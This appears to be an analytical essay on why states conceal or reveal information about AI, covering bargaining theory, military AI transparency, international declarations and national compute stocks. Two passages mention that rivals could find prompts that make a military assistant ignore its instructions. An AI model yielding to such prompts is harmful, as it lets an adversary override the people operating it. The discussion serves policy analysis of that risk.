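Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each state, the $50 it can expect to win minus the $20 cost, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B shares c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> of the prize, both prefer a deal to fighting if it gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

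If each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants the best possible deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to protect a plan of attack or avoid looking like the aggressor.

Announcing one's strength does not help, because if a rival demanded less from every state that claimed to be strong, every state would claim to be strong and the rival would learn nothing. Fearon thinks a claim becomes informative only when making it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not accept, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking a leader's reputation at home. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) reach a similar result for cyber conflict, where a defender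 can rarely prove what it could do in retaliation. In their model, a defender cannot always signal its true capability clearly, because weak defenders would send the same signals if rivals believed them.

Fearon's two main historical cases illustrate different reasons for secrecy. In one, the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure beforehand that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan would have gained in the negotiations if Russia had known how good the Japanese army was. But Russia would not have believed a bare claim, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. Japan therefore kept quiet for security reasons, which made the bargaining worse.

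In July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria against Serbia. He feared that the truth would make Germany look like the aggressor, which would turn British opinion against it and lose him the Social Democrats' support at home. His wish to keep Britain uncertain was a bargaining reason for secrecy. The secrecy also hurt Germany, because the British foreign secretary may not have understood until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning.

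Fearon admits that theorists had not worked out how far concealing military strength explains such disagreements. Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly chance. In Fearon's second explanation for war, both sides know everything relevant but still cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to AI and gives more weight to the second. If that is right, telling a rival more about one's AI programme would remove only part of the danger of war.

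### When states choose to reveal

States sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) looks at capabilities that may stop working once an adversary learns of them. Unlike a tank, a method of disabling an enemy's missiles through a software flaw may become useless when the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can fix the flaw. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so its owner has to choose between its military and its political value.

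Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state's choice to hide or disclose a capability depends on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond. A state will hide a unique capability that the adversary could quickly counter. According to East German intelligence, the United States had such a capability in the early 1980s, a programme called CANOPY WING for jamming the systems Soviet commanders used to control their forces. Washington said nothing about it. But in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to listen, and it could expect the Soviet air defence bureaucracy to resist expensive changes to its communications.

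A state may keep a capability secret at one time and reveal it at another, as Long explained on International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the tracking gave a warning of war that nothing else did, and because the Soviets could probably learn to evade it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, gave the secret away, and the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability, and this time admirals discussed it in open testimony to Congress. The Americans had concluded that the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines even if they knew about the tracking, and they wanted Moscow to believe that it could not catch up.

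The framework suggests that states will guard some AI secrets more closely than others. If a government's AI system finds a flaw in the software of a rival's power grid, the government will probably say nothing, because the rival could patch the flaw within days of hearing about it. But the government may willingly publicise a large new group of data centres, because a rival would need years to match it.

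Green and Long think that revealing a capability works best in peacetime, because in a crisis the adversary may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* uses formal models and historical cases to identify some crises in which revealing a capability is worthwhile, such as when it can replace military action. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss another drawback, the risk that the technology will spread.

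In *Article Review 145*, the naval scholar James Holmes (2020) adds that impressions can matter as much as facts. He recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they stored their better missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet Union therefore had little reason to invite anyone aboard to compare the ships.

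### Israel's nuclear ambiguity

Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its governments have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce such weapons into the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding, which historians have reconstructed from later documents. Israel would neither test a weapon nor declare one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear complex, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israel imprisoned him for eighteen years but still did not confirm that it had nuclear weapons.

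Almost every government believes that Israel has nuclear weapons, so acknowledging them would do little to help anyone attack it. But acknowledgement would put pressure on Arab governments to seek their own and raise awkward questions in Washington, where the law restricts aid to some countries that acquire nuclear weapons. Silence gives Israel much of the deterrent effect without these problems. Israel probably has ordinary security reasons for hiding the warheads' design and location, but its refusal to say whether they exist is mainly a bargaining secret.

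Smaller states can also gain from ambiguity about AI. Tran describes how South Korea, Singapore and India put off commitments to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. They withhold their intentions rather than their capabilities, and this secrecy is most useful while both great powers still hope to influence them.

### Why silence does not give the weak away

An argument from economics implies that secrets of this kind should not last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do, but it also applies to states that want to look strong.

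In a simple model, ten states have different strengths, numbered 1 to 10. Each knows its own strength and can prove it. The others assume that any silent state has the average strength of all the silent states. If nobody speaks, that average is 5.5, so state 10 does better by proving its strength. The average of the remaining nine is 5, so state 9 speaks too. The average then falls to 4.5, and state 8 speaks. At each step, the strongest silent state, with strength n, is treated as though its strength were (n + 1)/2, which is less than n until only state 1 is left. State 1 gains nothing by speaking, but its silence reveals its strength anyway. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

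Between rival states, several of the assumptions behind this argument tend to fail.

Disclosure is informative only if others can check it. If states can claim any capability they like, every state will claim the highest score and nobody will learn anything. This is the problem Fearon described, in which states have an incentive to misrepresent their capabilities. A government that announced how well its best military model performed would face the same problem unless it let outsiders run the tests.

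For every state to disclose, disclosure must also have no downside. Suppose that proving its strength loses a state 2 points, perhaps because the inspectors also see other things (the transparency–security trade-off). States 6 to 10 still disclose. State 5 would be left with 3 points if it disclosed, which is also the average of states 1 to 5, so it gains nothing by disclosing. The five weakest states can all stay silent, and their rivals cannot tell them apart.

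Voluntary disclosure about AI fails most seriously when revealing a strength helps a rival copy or counter it. Suppose ten states have strengths from 1 to 10, and rivals treat each silent state as having the average strength of those that stay silent. If all ten stay silent, each is treated as having a strength of 5.5. If proving its strength costs a state half of it, State 10 would be left with 5 and every other state with less, so none discloses. Rivals then cannot infer a state's strength from its silence, and the strongest state would lose the most strength by disclosing.

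The argument also assumes that everyone knows the silent state has the information and wants to look strong. A government may be silent because it has never added up its national compute, or it may prefer to look weak because it fears provoking a rival. Even when both assumptions hold, people draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory study by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, found that people receiving information were not suspicious enough of those who withheld it.

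A government may therefore keep quiet about its AI even if it has no wrongdoing or weakness to hide. Whom it would be willing to tell, and when, is better evidence of its reasons than its silence.

### Four questions

A state's reason for secrecy affects whether it will tell an ally. If it fears only attack, it often will, provided the ally can keep the secret. In 1904, for example, the British, who had recently allied with Japan, knew its army much better than other Europeans did. If the secret is commercial, the ally may be the government the state least wants to tell. A state that keeps a secret for bargaining reasons may tell an ally in private, as Israel apparently told the United States.

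Would it tell a sworn international body? Chemical companies have shown that firms can accept this. The OPCW's staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, according to OPCW (2015). Five years would outlast most commercial AI secrets, though not a method of making a pathogen. A state with a security reason might agree if the body needed to see very little. One with a bargaining reason has more cause to refuse however well the body keeps secrets, because a bare finding such as "this state has the weapon" would end the uncertainty. (The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied what such bodies can do with information they keep confidential.)

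Whether a state would exchange a secret for equivalent information from a rival can help show why it keeps the secret. A state that withholds information for bargaining should agree to share it if the rival offers enough. A security secret is harder to trade, since learning about the rival's weakness does not repair one's own. If a government traded a commercial secret, it would collect the benefit while the firm bore the loss. A refusal is weak evidence against a bargaining motive, because a state holding out for a better offer will also refuse the first one.

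The last question is whether the state would disclose the information to anyone after two years. Most commercial AI secrets will have lost their value by then. A security secret will still be sensitive if the weakness it conceals remains, as it might in a weapon that stays in service for decades. A bargaining secret lasts as long as the negotiation does, which in Israel's case has been more than half a century.

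| Would the state tell... | Security reason | Commercial reason | Bargaining reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally? | Usually, if the ally can keep the secret | Often not, if the ally has competing firms | Often, in private |
| A sworn international body? | Sometimes, if it needs to see little | Usually, with good safeguards | Rarely, if the body will report its finding |
| A rival that reciprocated? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, at the right price |
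| Anyone, after two years? | Only if the weakness has gone | Usually | Only if the negotiation is over |

Some secrets are kept for both commercial and security reasons. Suppose an American developer finds a method that cuts the compute needed to train a frontier model by a third, and the US government learns of it. Washington would not tell France, because a French developer would use the method and a Chinese spy might find it in a French ministry. It would not tell an international body, because the method takes only two pages to describe, and an inspector could remember it and later work for a competitor or a rival government. It would not trade the method to China, which could use it to outsell American firms or build a stronger military than America's. After two years, Washington would probably no longer mind who knew, because other laboratories would have found the method or something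 better.

Commercial and security reasons both lead a government to withhold the same information, so it can cite whichever is more convenient. Its response to a proposed sale would show which reason applies. If a US developer agreed to license a secret method to a French company and Washington blocked the deal, the government's concern would be security. If Washington allowed the deal, it had been protecting the developer's property, which the developer was free to give up.

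## Military and intelligence AI programmes

Governments have excluded military and intelligence AI from nearly every AI law and agreement they have made. The category covers any AI-based system that armed forces and intelligence services use, develop or buy.

Some military and intelligence AI is already in use. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, identifies vehicles and buildings in aerial images. Other systems, such as pilotless fighters, are still being tested. Armed forces also buy commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Intelligence agencies use AI to translate intercepted calls, sort satellite images and look for flaws in foreign software.

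Much military and intelligence AI work is routine. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) lists recruitment, training, logistics and equipment maintenance among the military uses of AI, and a rival would learn little of value from a ministry's software for scheduling truck repairs. Marijan is mainly concerned with systems that select targets or advise commanders on using force, and states publish the least about how well these perform.

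### What states publish

Governments publish a good deal about how they intend to use military AI. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom published a defence AI strategy in 2022, and China has sent position papers on military AI to UN meetings.

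Some governments also publish budgets. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion from Congress for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Governments disclose much less about intelligence spending. The United States reported $76.5 billion for its National Intelligence Program in 2024, but did not say how much of it paid for AI.

| | What some states publish | What they usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
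| Systems in use | Names of some systems, general policy on human control | Error rates, conditions in which a system fails, rules for particular operations |
| Programmes in development | Budget lines, unclassified research contracts | Test records, reasons for cancelling a project |
| Commercial models under contract | Supplier and maximum value of some contracts | Suppliers in classified work, the model version in each system, changes made for the customer |
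| Intelligence uses | Ethical principles, sometimes a total budget | Nearly everything else |

Withheld facts sometimes become public, and not always against the military's wishes. In 2024 the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reported figures from an officer showing that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The snow figure is useful to an enemy, so what the army considered dangerous to reveal seems to have depended on who was speaking and why.

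Marijan distinguishes *internal transparency*, which lets a military's own staff understand and check its systems, from *external transparency* towards other governments and the public. Most official promises concern the internal kind, so a government can keep them fully without telling other governments anything.

### Exclusions in law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. A private firm that builds a targeting system for a European army therefore has no duty under the act to document it for the EU's AI Office.

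This exclusion is partly a decision to keep secrets, but it also reflects the EU's limited power to regulate national security, which its treaties leave to member states. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects secrecy directly, by allowing a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must report on how they apply it. Article 3 states that matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A government also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. A government could choose to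 report on its intelligence agencies' use of AI, but the convention gives it no incentive to do so.

In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, but exempted AI "used in defense or national security systems". Later White House rules exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. The 2024 lists covered more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, with none from the Defense Department. A White House framework issued in October 2024 required national security agencies to compile their own annual inventories of high-impact uses and send them to the president's national security adviser. Where agencies complied, the government had this information and chose not to share it with other states.

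These exclusions remove the duty to report but do not forbid governments to publish anything. Classification rules then determine what governments may publish. China's law on state secrets restricts publication more directly, since it lists national defence and the activities of the armed forces among the subjects that can be secret.

### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By March 2024, when the State Department held the first full meeting, 54 states had endorsed its ten measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, and Marijan reports that Canada and Portugal took charge of the one on accountability and transparency.

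The declaration covers transparency only within each state. Measure F, as Marijan quotes it, calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". An endorsing state could follow this measure without showing its allies any of its tests.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the document from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. The United States endorsed the Seoul document, but China did not.

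Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, and that the United States and China both opted out. By July, the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the list, but it does not show whether they refused or never took part.

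The A Coruña document has 20 principles, one of which encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Each state decides for itself what meets that condition, so the principle covers only information that a government already thinks is harmless to share. Even so, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

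Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants responsible limits but fears accepting them when its adversaries do not. This better explains why governments are reluctant to restrict weapons than why they are reluctant to describe their oversight, because a government can tell its rivals which official must approve a new weapon without giving up the weapon. RSIS doubts that a fourth summit will take place.

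In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to gather governments' views on military AI, and his report the following year reproduced their submissions. The request covered the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI for peace and security, apart from lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN discusses separately. It did not cover what systems governments had built. The submissions are useful for learning which legal rules a government thinks apply to military AI, but they are a poor guide to whether its systems work.

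### The Shenzhen understanding

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's preferred term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published by The Straits Times.

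Bessent was well placed to know, since he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, but VOA found that no written statement recorded the agreement. The closest is the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes the state news agency Xinhua. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that Xi called for closer communication and coordination. Neither passage mentions military decisions, and both record what Xi proposed, not what Trump accepted.

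Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, whose four points concern UN reform, petroleum supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence against Bessent's account, because Russia would have had to agree to any passage about it.

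Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work.

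Bessent described an agreement, and China publicly favours human control of AI in general, but whether Xi accepted the military wording is unconfirmed. Bessent also gave two versions of that wording. One requires human involvement in any military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target in a border skirmish, while the other covers only major operations and would allow it. "Involved" could mean that a commander approves each strike, or only that one launched a swarm of drones an hour earlier.

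President Biden and President Xi reached an earlier, firmer agreement in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covered a much narrower subject and also had no means of verification, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each could quote it back to the other.

### Testing the security argument

The standard defence of secrecy about military AI is that disclosure would help an enemy. The argument needs four premises.

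1. Rivals do not already have the information.
2. Rivals could use it to attack, evade or outbuild the state.
3. The state has no safer version of it to release.
4. Secrecy prevents more harm than it causes.

The security argument for withholding information about military AI depends partly on rivals not already having it. Military AI is hard to hide completely, because firms advertise, soldiers talk and journalists investigate. Marijan describes how reporters revealed that the Israeli military was using AI systems to generate targets in Gaza. Israel replied that it was not using AI to select targets without human involvement, and gave little information on how the systems worked. By then the systems' existence was no longer secret, so security could justify withholding only the details, which Hamas or Iran might still not have known. A government usually can't be sure what its enemies know,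 so it can reasonably assume they are ignorant of a few important facts. If it assumes they are ignorant of everything, this part of the argument can never fail.

A rival could use some of the information. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by Marijan, argues that an opponent has good reason to push a war into conditions that an AI system has not been trained for. If an army trained its reconnaissance software on images from Ukraine, an enemy that knew this might prefer to fight in a desert, where the software would probably do worse. Knowledge of the training data could also help an enemy corrupt it. Descriptions of test conditions and training data therefore deserve protection for as long as the system is in service.

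The case for withholding rules for use is more mixed. Suppose a ship's defences may fire without human approval when a missile is less than twenty seconds away. An enemy that knew this threshold could send cheap decoys to trigger the guns and use up their ammunition. Publishing the general rule that people must judge when to use force gives an enemy no such opening. Directive 3000.09, which sets out the American version of this rule, has been public since 2012, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to defeat an American weapon. This is partly because the directive does not say what level of judgment is "appropriate".

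The weakest part of a state's case for secrecy is often its claim that no safer version of the information could be published. Senior Pentagon officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress required yearly reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A published count of approvals and waivers would give an enemy very little help in defeating any one weapon, though a jump from none to six in a year would suggest that new weapons are close. A large military could publish the count two years late and lose almost nothing.

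Whether secrecy or disclosure does more harm is the hardest part to judge. Secrecy can make accidents more dangerous. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that rivals are more likely to believe a state that blames an incident on a system's weakness if the state has already disclosed that weakness. If a state first mentions the fault after its drone has sunk a patrol boat, the explanation will sound like an excuse.

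This benefit is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. Without them, a defence ministry can't weigh the risk of a misunderstood accident against the risk of helping an enemy. Officials facing this uncertainty will usually choose secrecy, because their superiors will blame them for a leak but probably not for a misunderstanding that disclosure might have prevented.

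### One model, two customers

The security argument for withholding information is harder to apply when a ministry and the public use the same commercial model. For example, a ministry might buy a chatbot model that millions of people already use, and the developer might then train it further on classified reports and connect it to the ministry's databases.

A rival's intelligence service can open an account and test the original model for as long as it likes, unless the developer notices. It can also search for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, and some of these will probably work on the ministry's version too. The model's name may therefore be the fact about the arrangement most worth protecting. The rival already knows the likely candidates from contract announcements, but it does not know which one the ministry uses to read intercepted messages.

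The EU's AI Act can also apply to the shared model but not to the ministry's modified system. Article 2(3) exempts only systems used "exclusively" for defence or security, so a developer that sells the model to the European public must still document it for the AI Office. The Office may therefore hold technical documents on a model that underlies an American military system, although it has no authority over that system and may not know it exists.

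*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines what a rival can learn at different points in an AI model's development, from its inputs (data, algorithms and compute), its capabilities, the applications built on it, and the way institutions deploy it. Data, algorithms and capabilities reveal little about whether a use is civilian or military. Hickey thinks compute is the most promising input for telling the two apart.

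Hickey finds it more useful to look at the effort of converting a civilian product into a military one. The buyer may have to test the model for combat, integrate it with weapons and make it work with old defence software. The longer this takes, the better a rival's chance of telling the two products apart. He also thinks a developer's policies on who may use its model, and for what, affect how other states interpret the sale.

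Published policies could give a rival state only limited reassurance. A company can change its policy quickly, and a ministry may negotiate an exception that stays classified. Hickey worked at OpenAI, which has civilian and military customers, and his emphasis on developers' policies suits a company that would like rival states to trust those policies. Still, a ministry could tell its rivals that it uses commercial models for summaries and translation but not to release weapons. That statement would not help anyone attack the ministry, but its rivals would have to decide whether to believe it.

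### A fault that both sides share

A state has no wish to help a rival fix a fault that endangers only the rival, such as drones that cannot recognise tanks in snow. But some faults endanger both countries. Suppose a state builds a missile warning system and finds that the model reports an attack whenever one satellite stops sending data. Its rival may have built a similar system with the same flaw, and a false alarm could lead the rival to launch its missiles. The state that found the fault would therefore be safer if both countries fixed it.

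The state still has a security reason to withhold the information in this case. A rival that learned of the fault before it was fixed could jam the satellite to make the state's commanders distrust their warnings. After the repair the danger is much smaller, and the state could share a safer version of the information by saying that models trained on complete data sometimes mistake missing data for an attack, without naming the system, the satellite or the test.

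The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about new American devices that kept nuclear weapons locked until someone entered a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He explained the locks' purpose but not how to defeat them. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war.

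Warning a rival about a fault in an AI model might reveal how the state built its own model, because the fault may come directly from the training data or design and the warning must be precise enough for the rival to find the same problem. Nuclear locks are easier to share in this respect, since a state can describe one without giving any detail of the weapon it protects. The case for warning the rival is strongest when the fault is common to many models and would cause a false alarm. It is weak when the fault only makes a system miss its targets, because fixing it gives the rival a better weapon and makes nobody else safer.

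States may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. A ministry that reports a false alarm in its warning system has to explain it to its own parliament, and perhaps to allies who rely on the same warnings. If the ministry has fixed the fault but still refuses to describe even the general problem to a nuclear-armed rival, fear of giving an enemy an advantage does not explain the refusal well.

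### Proposals for data exchange

Shoker and colleagues propose that states exchange the results of tests on military AI, starting with those that endorsed the Political Declaration. The tests would include evaluations and *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. States could also hold private joint exercises, similar to diplomatic war games, to see how a model responds. If these built enough trust, they could then exchange questionnaires about training data and the prompts their testers had used.

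The proposal treats such exchanges as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make states more predictable to each other. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. They also argue that test results show what a model does without showing how its developers built it, which reduces the trade-off between transparency and security.

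Disclosing what a model can do while withholding how it was trained works well for a commercial model, where the method is usually the valuable secret. For a weapon, the capability itself may be the secret. A military that revealed how often its software detected a submarine would tell the submarine's owner what it wanted to know, even if the training method stayed secret. Disclosing prompts is worse, because an adversary could use a prompt that makes a military assistant ignore its instructions until somebody fixes the model.

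The comparison with missile launches also has a weakness. A launch notice gives a date and the launch and impact areas, and the recipient can confirm the launch with its own satellites and radar. The recipient has no similar way to check a test result. A government could test a weaker model than the one it fields, choose easy questions or leave out the failures. Joint exercises would help verify only the model used in them. Shoker and colleagues accept that even honest testing gives a partial picture, because human testers can't try enough inputs to reveal everything a large model can do.

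They also think that states will take part only if they already agree on what the risks are, and hope that sharing test results will help create this agreement. This is somewhat circular, but starting with the Political Declaration's endorsers, who are mostly friendly with one another, could help. However, the accidents that might start a war are between rivals, and China has not endorsed the declaration. Shoker and Hickey, two of the four writers, worked at OpenAI when they made the proposal, and its emphasis on frontier models and on including their developers fits the company's interests. Many military systems, such as image classifiers on drones, are smaller and come from defence contractors.

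Other proposals ask for less sensitive information. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet, on the model of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Each side could see for itself whether the other's vessels kept to the rules. Marijan revives SIPRI's 2015 suggestion that states exchange their standards and procedures for deploying autonomous weapons and describe the degree and type of human control in each. She doubts that states will share how they certify systems for use in new conditions.

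SIPRI's suggestion would suit the Shenzhen understanding. The United States and China could each list the military decisions that their commanders may not leave to a machine, and say whether a person must approve every strike or only the start of an operation. Neither could verify the other's list, but each would learn what the other thinks it agreed to. A list written in general terms would reveal little about any weapon.

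## National stocks of computing power

Military and civilian AI run on mostly the same chips, so a government that learns little about a rival's military programmes can still learn something by counting the rival's chips. None of the five channels includes such a count, and no government appears to have published a full count for its own country.

### What a full count would include

A full account of a country's compute stock would cover the number and type of its AI chips, where they are, who owns them, what share could work together on a large training run, and how much capacity the country's firms rent abroad.

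Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert counts of them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The H100, released in 2022, became the standard chip for training large models. Under the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. Many of the public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

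The unit is a better measure of capacity for training models than for running them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) notes that Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but can run some models about as well, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

The same chip can be counted in different countries' totals. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Counting by owner would put those chips in Singapore, counting by location would put some of them in Malaysia, and counting by user would put them in China. In a crisis, Malaysia could seize the data centres on its territory, and Washington could press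 the company to cut off its Chinese customers.

The share of a country's computing power that is available for large training runs is the hardest part to measure. A large run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, and many chips are in use for other work. The biggest cloud firms rent capacity to customers, train their own models, and run products such as advertising systems. Epoch AI says it can't tell which of these uses the most computing power.

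A stock also differs from a *flow*, which is what a country buys in a year, and from *use*, which is what its chips are doing. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that rate holds, the total sold to date also grows 2.5-fold a year, so only 40% of it had been sold a year ago and 16% two years ago. A declaration of a country's stock would therefore go out of date much faster than a declaration of its tanks.

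### What is already public

China announces national totals, but they are hard to interpret. Its "East Data, West Computing" project, which builds data centres in the western provinces, aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The target refers to 32-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, so it equals about 4.5 million H100s. At 16-bit precision, which is faster because the numbers are shorter, an H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion, and 300 exaflops would equal only about 300,000 of them. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the precision.

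The TOP500 list, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, depends on owners submitting their machines. In 2019 and 2021 the United States put Chinese supercomputer firms and several national supercomputing centres on its trade blacklist, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems. Pilz and colleagues presume that the owners wanted to avoid scrutiny and sanctions. China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place and kept it in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The November list has 18 Chinese and 163 American systems.

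China's return to the TOP500 revealed little about its AI capacity. The TOP500 test solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores on the test, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that LineShine, the Chinese machine, has no AI accelerators. China may have chosen to publicise LineShine because it brought prestige without showing how many AI chips the country has.

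Company accounts are more useful, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue to investors, and analysts can divide it by estimated prices to estimate how many chips they sold. This method misses Google's TPUs, which Google doesn't sell as ordinary products. Chipmakers also often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may be months before the chips are running in a data centre.

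Pilz and colleagues published the main public dataset of individual machines in April 2025. They searched company announcements, the TOP500 list and other public sources for AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems of AI chips on one campus that, when they opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They found about 500 from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that these made up only 10–20% of the world's total capacity. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China had about 15%.

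The dataset captured 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, none of Apple's, and only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale to China. Owners also described their systems vaguely, for example as having "thousands" of chips. Pilz and colleagues still think the national shares are about right, because they could check them against other estimates, but they can't say whether China's apparent rise to 40% in early 2022 was real. The size of the American lead depends on the unit. The US total was nearly eight times China's in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000), but less than five times China's in 16-bit arithmetic.

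The public record on China may also be shrinking. Pilz and colleagues didn't publish how they found Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or started serving malware. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The latest estimates use trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. Epoch AI also tracks 96 of the largest known AI data centres, which together have 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro.

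### Estimating China's stock

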